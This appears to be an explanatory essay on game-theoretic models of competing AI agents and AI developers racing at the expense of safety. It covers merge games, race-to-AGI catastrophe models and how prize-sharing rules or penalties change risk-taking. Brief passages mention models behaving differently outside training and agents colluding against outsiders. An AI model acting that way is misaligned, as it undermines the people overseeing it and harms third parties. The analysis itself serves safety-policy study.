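# Competing AI agents: does removing the reward for risky racing reduce accidents?

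## The question and the argument behind it

An AI system that moves faster and leaves less margin for error may get ahead of its rivals. If getting ahead earns a reward, the extra danger can be worthwhile for that system even when every competitor would do better with less of it. One proposed remedy is a shared rule that removes the reward. The idea is that agents with nothing to gain from racing will stop, making collisions and other failures rarer. This is plausible, but it combines several claims, and some of them can be false even if the others are true.

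For example, when one automated car is on a motorway and another is on the ramp that joins it, only one of them can take the gap ahead first. The cars may well belong to competing companies. Waymo already runs robotaxis in Los Angeles and Amazon's Zoox tests its own vehicles there, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Engineers often model such a merge as a game for two players. In *A Game Theory Based Ramp Merging Strategy for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021), each car chooses to lead or to follow, and the car on the ramp has the stronger reason to push ahead because it is running out of lane. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), each car chooses whether to yield.

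Each car is an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal or earn a reward. The reward, or payoff, is the number that an agent's training or pay pushes it to maximize. Slowing early to leave room is the Safe action, and accelerating into the gap is the Unsafe action, which is faster but more likely to end in an accident. An accident is any unintended harmful event, such as a drone hitting a gate in a race or a project failing. The gain from racing is how much more reward a car gets by choosing Unsafe instead of Safe, ignoring accidents and keeping the other car's choice the same.

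### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function, a formula that scores the results of an agent's actions. The agent tries out actions over many simulated drives, and the training program makes those that lead to high scores more likely. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. A drive continues after a collision, so a manoeuvre that raises the chance of reaching the goal by 10 percentage points raises the average score as long as it raises the chance of a collision by less than about 13 points. The relative sizes of the reward and the penalties therefore determine how much risk is worth taking, and nobody has to tell the agent to take it.

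Changing the exchange rate changes how an agent drives. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give each simulated driver a randomly drawn collision penalty, which also grows with speed, to produce different kinds of driver. For a merge like the one above, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) uses a single weight to measure a car's aggressiveness. The higher the weight, the more the car favours holding its speed over keeping a safe distance. In a racing game, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) compares agents whose reward put almost no weight on collisions with agents whose reward penalised them heavily. The lightly penalised agents attempted to overtake far more often and finished in better places.

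A language-model agent gets its goal less directly. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers first train a model on very large amounts of data and then refine it, partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. To turn the model into an agent, they add tools, such as a web browser, and software that lets it plan and act. A user then often states the goal in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in which the higher authority prevails when instructions conflict. OpenAI also admits that training can teach behaviour that its specification does not call for, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The points in a contest reach a language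 model as text in its instructions, so they do not automatically act as a reward. How much they affect its choices depends on its training and the rest of its instructions.

### When racing is the best reply

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the merge can turn out badly for both cars. Suppose that going first is worth 10 points. If both cars play Safe, or both play Unsafe, each has an even chance of going first, which is worth 5 points on average. If only one plays Unsafe, that car goes first for certain. Playing Unsafe therefore gains a car 5 points whatever the other car does, because it gets 10 instead of 5 against a Safe rival and 5 instead of 0 against an Unsafe one. Suppose also that each Unsafe action adds a one-in-ten chance of a collision, in which each car loses 20 points. Each Unsafe action then lowers each car's payoff by 2 points on average. The table shows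 the first car's payoff, followed by the second car's.

| | Second car plays Safe | Second car plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First car plays Safe | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| First car plays Unsafe | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

In either column, the first car earns 3 points more with Unsafe than with Safe, so Unsafe is a dominant action, meaning it is best whatever the others do. The same holds for the second car. Both therefore play Unsafe and get 1 point each, although they would get 5 each if both played Safe. This outcome is also an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. A car that switched to Safe alone would fall from 1 point to −2.

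Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that players can reach this outcome knowing only their own payoffs. Trust does not help, because a player certain that the other would keep silent would still do better by confessing. Formal race models start from a similar tension between speed and safety.

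The stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but its outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. There are two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and both hunters prefer the first. But hunting stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. If one hunter moves first and the other can see it, the first can choose stag knowing the other will follow. Moving first doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because the second player still prefers to defect.

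A rule meant to stop a race can turn one of these games into the other without stopping the race. Suppose a rule cancels the 5-point gain of a car that pushes past a Safe rival, but does not apply when both cars push. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe now earns 3 points and Safe earns 5. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe still earns 1 and Safe −2. The merge has become a stag hunt, and two cars that each expect the other to push will keep racing, although both would earn more if both played Safe. A more thorough rule would make the car that goes first give half of its 10 points to the other in every case. Pushing would then bring no gain, and Safe would earn 2 points more than Unsafe whatever the rival did.

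### Whose risk it is, and what a rule can charge for

In the example, an Unsafe action causes 4 points of harm. The car that takes it bears 2 points, which are private risk. The other car bears the remaining 2, which are shared risk, a term that also covers harm to outsiders such as a pedestrian. An agent that maximises only its own reward weighs the gain of 5 against only the 2 points it bears itself. The split also determines how much of the gain a rule has to remove. In the example, cutting the gain below 2 points is enough to make Safe the better choice for the agent. If the harm fell entirely on outsiders, any remaining gain would keep Unsafe the better choice, and removing all of it would only make the agent indifferent.

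A penalty for accidents, unlike a rule that removes the gain, leaves the prize in place and subtracts points for each collision. Since an Unsafe action adds a collision only one time in ten, the penalty in the example would have to be 30 points per collision to cancel Unsafe's 3-point advantage, or 60 points if half of all collisions went unpunished. A penalty on the Unsafe action itself would need to be only 3 points, but somebody would have to observe the action each time. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) analysed the corresponding legal choice between making people pay for the harm they cause and regulating their conduct beforehand. He found that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay in full, whether they will be sued, and what each system costs to run.

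Unlike removing the prize, an accident penalty gives agents, or the people who train them, a reason to get better at predicting collisions, since every avoided collision saves money or points. How much this advantage matters depends on why agents collide.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can fail together even when none of them is racing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Either practice works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed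 to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment offered no reward for racing, so removing such a reward could not have prevented these failures.

Conflict, in the report's broad sense, occurs when agents whose goals partly differ end up with an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for the others. Two cars that both play Unsafe are an example. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents who both want a prize only one can win have different goals, so wanting the same thing does not put them in the miscoordination class. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high. The report separates all of these from failures caused by agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their aims.

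Two agents can both want to avoid a crash and still race, because each weighs its possible gain against the loss from a crash multiplied by the chance of one. In the example above, an agent would lose 20 points in a collision and gain only 5 from the risk, yet Unsafe is still the better choice. Car crashes are therefore harder to classify than they seem. Hammond and colleagues place two autonomous vehicles on the same road close to the miscoordination end, because both would lose far more in a collision than either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

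One way to classify an accident is to ask what the agent would have done had it predicted its rival's move correctly. If it would have tried to pass anyway, it chose the risk, whereas if it would have braked, the accident came from a bad prediction. Changing the reward directly affects only the first kind of accident, though slower driving may also leave more time to correct a bad prediction.

### The five premises

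The argument for removing the gain from racing has five premises. If the first three hold, agents will play Unsafe less often. The other two connect that change to the number of accidents.

1. *The gain from getting ahead is what makes the risky action pay.* This would be false if Unsafe earned more than Safe even without a rival, for example because a faster trip is worth more to the passenger whoever goes first.

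2. *A rule can take that gain away.* This would be false if the gain came from somewhere the rule-maker cannot reach, such as customers who prefer the faster service, or if nobody could tell Unsafe actions from Safe ones.

3. *Agents change their behaviour when the gain goes.* This would be false if agents carried on as before, as a controller might when its training ended before the rule came in, or a language model whose habits do not depend on the points at stake.

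4. *Accidents come from risks that agents choose, not from failure to foresee one another.* This would be false if most accidents happened between agents that expected to get through without harm. The premise can also be partly true, and then it limits what the rule can do: if agents knowingly risked only a third of their accidents, ending every such risk would directly prevent no more than a third.

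5. *The risk does not return in another form.* This would be false if agents found a new way to compete that the rule does not cover, or if the end of rivalry led them to take less care or to collude against outsiders, so that the harm saved in one place reappeared in another.

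## How a race makes risk pay

The first premise is that the risky action is worthwhile because of the gain from getting ahead. This was true in the merge example because of the invented numbers. Formal models of races show when it holds more generally, and when a developer would take the same risk without a rival. Most of these models describe companies or research teams competing to build AI, and their numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

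### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers who must each complete the same amount of work. A developer that plays Safe needs W rounds to finish and pays a cost c in every round for precautions. One that plays Unsafe avoids this cost and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In each round the two also split an income b from the products they already sell, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the developers share if they finish together.

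A developer that always plays Unsafe has a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. One that plays Unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Han and colleagues also include a chance that somebody detects Unsafe play. This chance doesn't affect where the boundaries fall in a short race, and the figures below leave it out.

For a short race the paper uses 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, an income of 4, a cost of 1 and an Unsafe speed of 1.5. Payoffs are averages per round. Two Safe developers split the prize and the income equally, so each earns 50 plus 2, less the cost of 1, or 51. An Unsafe developer facing a Safe one finishes in about 67 rounds, so it would earn 150 a round from the whole prize and 2.4 from its larger share of the income. If the setback probability is 0.6, it keeps this only 40 per cent of the time and averages 61. Its Safe rival wins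 no prize and earns 0.6. Two Unsafe developers average 30.8 each.

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma like the one at the merge. An agent that plays Unsafe earns 61 instead of 51 against a Safe rival, and 30.8 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

### From payoffs to behaviour

To predict behaviour from the payoff table, Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which assumes that successful behaviour spreads by imitation. In their model, 100 players race one another in pairs. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other player earns and β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. The chance is 50 per cent when both earn the same. With β at 0.1, the value in the paper's main results, it rises to about 73 per cent when the other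 player earns 10 points more.

Very occasionally a player tries a strategy at random. Usually the new strategy dies out, but sometimes it spreads until everyone uses it. Han and colleagues calculate how likely one Unsafe player is to take over a Safe population, and vice versa. From these chances they work out what fraction of the time the population spends in each state. A strategy is "selected" if the population spends most of its time using it.

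In a large population, Safe takes over more easily than Unsafe if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to play either, which game theorists call risk dominance. In the example above, Safe averages 25.8 and Unsafe averages 45.9, so Unsafe is selected. This can happen without anyone reasoning about the game. But this test is less suited to a handful of firms running one race than to a large field of competitors who can watch and copy one another.

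### Three regions of risk

In a short race the final prize dwarfs everything else, so the small terms b and c drop out and two simple boundaries remain.

Two Safe developers each earn B/2W a round, and two Unsafe developers each earn (1 − p)sB/2W. The Safe pair earns more when (1 − p)s is less than 1, or equivalently when p exceeds 1 − 1/s. For a speed of s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.33.

Imitation selects the strategy with the larger total payoff against the two kinds of opponent. Safe earns B/2W against Safe and almost nothing against Unsafe. Unsafe earns (1 − p)sB/W against Safe and half as much against Unsafe, for a total of 3(1 − p)sB/2W. Safe has the larger total when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78 for a speed of s = 1.5.

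The table gives the payoffs per round at four levels of risk.

| Setback probability | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Better for the pair | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 51 | 0.6 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Safe | Safe |

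Between the two boundaries, 0.33 and 0.78, developers race even though they would jointly do better by playing Safe. Above 0.78 they already play Safe, and below 0.33 forcing them to do so would leave them worse off. Han and colleagues therefore argue that a regulator should intervene only between the two boundaries.

The first premise fails below the lower boundary. A developer with no rival would earn B/W a round by playing Safe and (1 − p)sB/W by playing Unsafe, so it would choose Unsafe whenever p is below 1 − 1/s. This is exactly the range in which two competing developers are better off playing Unsafe. When p is below 0.33, finishing early is valuable enough in itself to make the risk worth taking, and a rule that removed only the advantage over a rival would leave that reason in place. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, a lone developer would play Safe, and a developer chooses Unsafe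 only because it has a rival.

This result depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes an early prize worth more than a late one. If developers cared only about their total payoff, any risk would leave two Unsafe developers worse off than two Safe ones, because they would share the same prize and sometimes lose it. How much of a given race falls below the lower boundary therefore depends on how much the people or firms involved value getting the prize early.

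In the middle region, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a setback probability of 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67, and a stag hunt above that. At 0.7, for example, the best reply to a Safe rival is Safe, which earns 51 instead of 45.7, but the best reply to an Unsafe rival is still Unsafe. Two developers who trusted each other could both stay Safe in the stag hunt without any change to the prize. But even at 0.9, a developer that expects its rival to play Unsafe does better by playing Unsafe too.

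That last result looks odd. It comes from the payoff formulas' assumption that a Safe developer gets no prize against an Unsafe one, even when the Unsafe one has a setback. In many real contests, if one competitor crashes, the one still running wins. If the Safe developer collected the prize in those cases and the other payoffs stayed the same, imitation would select Safe above a setback probability of about 0.54 instead of 0.78, and the dilemma would shrink by more than half.

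### Longer races and wider harm

In a long race, the prize matters little. Spread over a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 points per round, so developers compete mainly for their current income. Speed then no longer affects the comparison between two Safe developers and two Unsafe ones, and the only advantage of Unsafe for the pair is that it saves the cost of precautions. With the same income and cost as before and no monitoring, two Safe developers earn 1 each per round and two Unsafe developers earn 2(1 − p) each, so Safe is better for both when p exceeds 0.5.

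A long race also gives developers time to respond to each other. Han and colleagues include a conditional strategy that plays Safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Such reciprocity often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it does little in a short race, because an Unsafe rival is already ahead and takes the prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) confirms that adding the strategy to a short race does not make behaviour safer. In a long race, though, the conditional strategy beats constant Unsafe play once p exceeds 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that developers in long races can be more cautious than is good for them, and that policy should sometimes encourage risk.

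This conclusion has a problem, at least where nobody monitors the developers. Against an Unsafe rival, the conditional player is Unsafe in every round after the first, but the payoff formula leaves out the setbacks this would cause. Including them would move the conditional player's boundary from 0.25 to 0.5, the point at which Safe becomes better for the developers anyway, so the conditional strategy would no longer create a range of excessive caution.

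So far, a setback has harmed only the developer that takes the risk. In a variation, Han and colleagues let it also destroy some or all of a Safe rival's earnings. This does not move the boundaries in the short race, because a Safe developer facing an Unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose. In the long race, it encourages Unsafe play, because playing Safe no longer protects a developer from its rival's setbacks.

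The model leaves out harm to outsiders. Han and colleagues use "social welfare" to mean the developers' average payoff. At a setback probability of 0.2, the two developers together earn about 21 points a round more if both play Unsafe than if both play Safe. If their setbacks harmed the public by more than that on average, and the public gained nothing from the faster development, Safe would be better for society even though Unsafe was still better for the developers. If a setback hurts only outsiders, the developer's own p is zero and Unsafe always wins. The region that Han and colleagues would leave unregulated is therefore safe to leave unregulated only if the developers bear nearly all the harm.

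### How much safety to give up

Developers can usually take some precautions but not others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled teams that choose how much safety to trade for speed. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

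A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At an enmity of 0 the team is equally happy whoever wins safely, and at 1 a rival's safe win is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the weaker team could win by choosing just under 0.5. It would accept the roughly 50 per cent chance of disaster because it would get nothing if the leader won. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, at which the weaker team could not win even with no safety at all. That leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With the same capabilities but enmity at 0.5, the leader can stay at 0.6, since the weaker team then expects as much from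 the leader's win as from overtaking it. The chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. More generally, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

This also explains why teams that know more about each other create more danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, a result that surprised the paper's authors. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to two thirds. Teams that know they are evenly matched drop nearly all their precautions, and the extra care taken by teams with a comfortable lead does not make up for it.

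More teams also increase the danger in this model, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. If there are five teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.2, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. All these results assume that teams choose once and cannot react, and that only the winner's precautions matter, so a reckless team that loses does no harm.

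### When one reckless rival endangers everyone

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumed instead that every competitor's technology goes into use, so any of them can cause the catastrophe. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in the contest that follows, but above some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest choice any player makes. Every player loses 1 in a catastrophe. Otherwise, a player gains a prize for winning and gets 0 for losing.

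A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival gives up power without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match that rival. In every equilibrium in which players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if they value winning very differently. The player that most wants to win determines which levels can be equilibria. Everyone choosing the loosest possible level is always an equilibrium. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, which players would reach if they moved in turn.

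The danger of that equilibrium depends on how much a small advantage improves a player's chance of winning. Polborn raises each player's power to an exponent α and gives the player a chance of winning equal to its share of the total. At a low α the contest is close to a lottery, while at a high α the strongest player almost always wins. In his numerical example, risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, and the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. With two rivals and the same prize, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent when α is 3 and 42 per cent when α is 30. A rule-maker could therefore lower the pressure by cutting the prize, but making the contest less sensitive to small leads may do as much.

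### Two rivals or many

The race models differ on whether extra competitors make things worse. Han and colleagues find that they do. In their short race, the lower boundary stays at 0.33 regardless of the number of developers, but the threshold above which Safe is selected rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.94 with five. A single Unsafe developer can take the prize from all the Safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

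Polborn finds that adding a first rival raises the risk of catastrophe, but adding more rivals lowers it. A developer on its own would choose a safer level than competitors do. In the example with α at 30, going from two players to five lowers the chance of catastrophe from 42 to 32 per cent. With more rivals, slightly loosening safety is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe would harm each player just as much as before. The risk falls in this way as long as no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

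A year after Polborn's earlier model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) points to the opposite conclusion. It studies firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, and both the pace and the risk go up. In the earlier model, restraint had no drawback apart from its effect on the contest, whereas here resources spent on safety cannot be spent on speed.

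Firms in this model may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This happens once the number of firms passes a critical level. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical level they also make it safer, because firms can do more safety work, but above it they make it more dangerous.

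A regulator who broke up a large developer could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which set of assumptions was closer to the truth. Polborn's earlier result holds only when each additional rival makes a small lead less useful, so it would not apply to a race in which whoever is slightly faster wins everything.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Competitors have two reasons to go too fast, even when a catastrophe would hurt them all. Each wants the prize, and each counts only its own share of the damage. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of each reason separately. In his model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.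 Racing labs cross the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

Gan then removes the contest for the prize but leaves the shared hazard in place. This closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 69 per cent if it carries a 25 per cent chance. These figures depend on removing the contest first, because the contest and the shared hazard reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the first case and 44 per cent in the second.

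These percentages give the first premise only limited support. Gan took the length of the race and the 75 per cent from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the effect attributed to the prize is whatever the other motives didn't account for. Even so, the exercise shows that a rule can abolish the prize completely and still leave labs going faster than they would jointly choose.

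### When competition does not raise risk

Competitors can also hold back without any rule, if the danger is large enough and they can see each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

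If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, either can be an equilibrium. At high risk, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Firms that are level then advance together at the pace of safety research, and a firm that gets too far ahead pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. This restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster or when firms care more about future profits.

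Here, information about a rival's progress makes restraint easier to sustain, the opposite of the effect Armstrong and colleagues found. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so learning that the race is close can only lead them to cut more corners. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can use the same knowledge to respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about their own lost profits. Restraint would be easier still if firms took the public's losses into account as well.

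A high shared risk does not have this effect in every model. In Polborn's model, a player cannot make itself safer by holding back once a rival has gone further, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that pauses can still affect what its rival does next.

Competition is also harmless in the model of Armstrong and colleagues if teams don't mind who wins, or if the leader's advantage in capability is at least as large as the enmity between teams, because the leader can then take every precaution. A drone far ahead on the last lap is in much the same position. In Gan's model, if labs publish every advance immediately, they slow down to the pace they would have agreed on, because none can get ahead and each bears the full hazard of its own research. Gan adds that real releases fall short of this, since labs publish late and keep some work private.

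## Abolishing the prize, sharing it or charging for speed

The second premise is that a rule can take away the gain from racing. A rule-maker could abolish the prize, so that finishing first earns nothing, or split it equally, so that everyone gets the same share whoever finishes first. The two penalties from the merge example, a charge for each Unsafe action and a penalty for each accident, leave the prize in place. In the same race, these rules lead to very different amounts of Unsafe play, and abolishing the prize can even give a player reason to take more risks.

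### The rules of the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turned the earlier race in rounds into a game that people could play for money. Two players act as companies developing a technology. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

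In each round, a player who chooses Safe also earns 1 point against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. A player who chooses Unsafe earns 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, which is 1.4 more than Safe would earn in either case. At the end, the player who is ahead wins a prize of 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

A player's chance of a setback is a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set p at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. If p is 0.6, a player that chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20 per cent chance of a setback, which would wipe out its prize and its payoffs from every round. But only the leader, or both players if they tie, can suffer a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same game to language models, points out that a player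 that ends up behind keeps its round payoffs no matter how often it played Unsafe.

Without setbacks, two Unsafe players would each earn 68 points over nine rounds, including half the prize, while two Safe players would each earn 59. With setbacks, the Safe pair does better once p exceeds about 0.13. At the lowest risk level, 0.1, both players therefore still do slightly better if they both race.

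### What one Unsafe round earns

Fernández Domingos and Han tested only the winner-take-all version of the game. The comparison below applies other prize rules to the game, so its figures are calculations, not experimental results. They assume the race lasts exactly nine rounds.

Suppose first that the rival plays Safe in all nine rounds. A player that does the same earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the tied prize, for a total of 59. If it plays Unsafe in just one round, it finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points before any setback. Even when p is 0.9, one Unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 per cent chance of losing those points, so the player averages 99.4.

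With n Unsafe rounds, where n is at least 1, the average payoff is

(109 + 1.4n)(1 − pn/9).

Against a Safe rival, a player's first Unsafe round gains 51.4 points before any setback, 50 from the rival's half of the prize and 1.4 from the round itself. Each later Unsafe round gains only 1.4, because the player is already winning. When p is 0.6 or 0.9, the extra risk outweighs that smaller gain, so the best reply is exactly one Unsafe round.

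If there is no prize, playing Safe throughout earns 9 points and playing n Unsafe rounds earns

(9 + 1.4n)(1 − pn/9).

Without the prize, the best reply to a Safe rival is two Unsafe rounds when p is 0.9 and four when p is 0.6. Abolishing the prize increases the number of Unsafe rounds because players no longer risk losing it. When p is 0.9, each additional Unsafe round adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a setback. A winner with more than 110 points would therefore lose about 11 points on average to earn another 1.4, while a player with only its round payoffs would lose little more than 1.

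An equal split gives each player 50 points whoever is ahead. Since there is no longer a winner for the setback to single out, suppose that either player can now suffer one. Against a Safe rival, n Unsafe rounds earn

(59 + 1.4n)(1 − pn/9).

An Unsafe round still brings in 1.4 points, but it now puts about 60 points at risk without winning any more of the prize. Safe is the best reply to a Safe rival once p exceeds 0.21. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a player earns a little less per round, so it has slightly less to lose and the threshold rises to 0.22. Above 0.22, Safe is dominant.

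Applying the setback to both players is an important part of this rule. If only the leader could suffer a setback, a player facing an always-Unsafe rival could play Unsafe in eight rounds, stay half a step behind and keep 66.6 points without risk, compared with 55.4 for playing Safe.

### When both players respond

A rival is unlikely to keep playing Safe while the other player takes its half of the prize. The table therefore compares the best reply to a rival that always plays Safe with equilibria in which both players choose their number of Unsafe rounds in advance and neither could do better by changing only its own number. In the versions with no prize and with an equal split, either player can suffer a setback.

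| Rule | p | Unsafe rounds against a Safe rival | Unsafe rounds in equilibrium | Average payoff | Chance of a setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.6 | 1 | 9 and 9 | 27.2 each | 60% each |
| Winner-take-all | 0.9 | 1 | 8 and 7 | 23.5 and 15.6 | 80% for the leader |
| No prize | 0.6 | 4 | 5 and 5 | 9.3 each | 33% each |
| No prize | 0.9 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 8.8 each | 20% each |
| Equal split | 0.6 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 59 each | None |
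| Equal split | 0.9 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 59 each | None |

Under winner-take-all, one Unsafe round wins against a rival that always plays Safe, two win against a rival that plays one, and so on. When p is 0.6, this escalation continues until both players are Unsafe in all nine rounds. When p is 0.9, it stops one step earlier, because the player with seven Unsafe rounds prefers to stay behind, where it keeps its round payoffs and can't suffer a setback.

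Abolishing the prize reduces risk once both players adjust to the change. When p is 0.9, it cuts the total number of Unsafe rounds from 15 to 4. But it also removes 100 points from the game and leaves both players with far fewer points than an equal split would. Sharing works better here because it removes the reward for being ahead while still giving each player a reason to avoid a setback.

The split has to be close to equal, though. If the winner keeps more than half, a Safe player can still get a larger share by playing one Unsafe round, which turns a tie into a win. Safe is the best reply to a Safe rival only if the winner's share is at most about 53 points when p is 0.6, or 55 when p is 0.9. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize would still leave the first Unsafe round worthwhile.

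An equal split does less to encourage safe play when there are more players. Pham and colleagues extend the round payoffs to groups of up to five, with the players at the front sharing the prize. If each of five players instead received 20 points whatever their position, Safe would be the best reply to four Safe rivals only when p exceeded about 0.60, compared with 0.21 for two players. Each player has less to lose, while an Unsafe round still earns about 1.3 points more than a Safe one.

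### Charges and penalties

A charge of 1.5 points for each Unsafe round would more than cancel the 1.4 points the round itself earns, but it would have almost no effect on the race, because the first Unsafe round also wins the other half of the prize. To stop a player from taking that round against a Safe rival, the charge has to be about 44 points when p is 0.6 and 40 when p is 0.9. It is lower at the higher risk because the setback is already a stronger deterrent. Stopping a player from matching a rival's single Unsafe round takes slightly more, about 47 and 45 points, because staying Safe would lose the player its half of the prize.

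These figures assume that somebody notices every Unsafe round and that players pay the charge even after a setback. The charge can be much smaller if the prize is abolished or shared. With no prize, 1.4 points a round is always enough. With an equal split, no charge is needed when p is 0.6 or 0.9. When p is 0.1, the split alone would leave both players Unsafe throughout, but adding a charge of less than 1 point a round would make Safe dominant. Under winner-take-all, it would take a charge of about 50 points just to deter the first Unsafe round against a Safe rival. But at this value of p, two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones, so the charge would make sense only if somebody else bore part of the harm.

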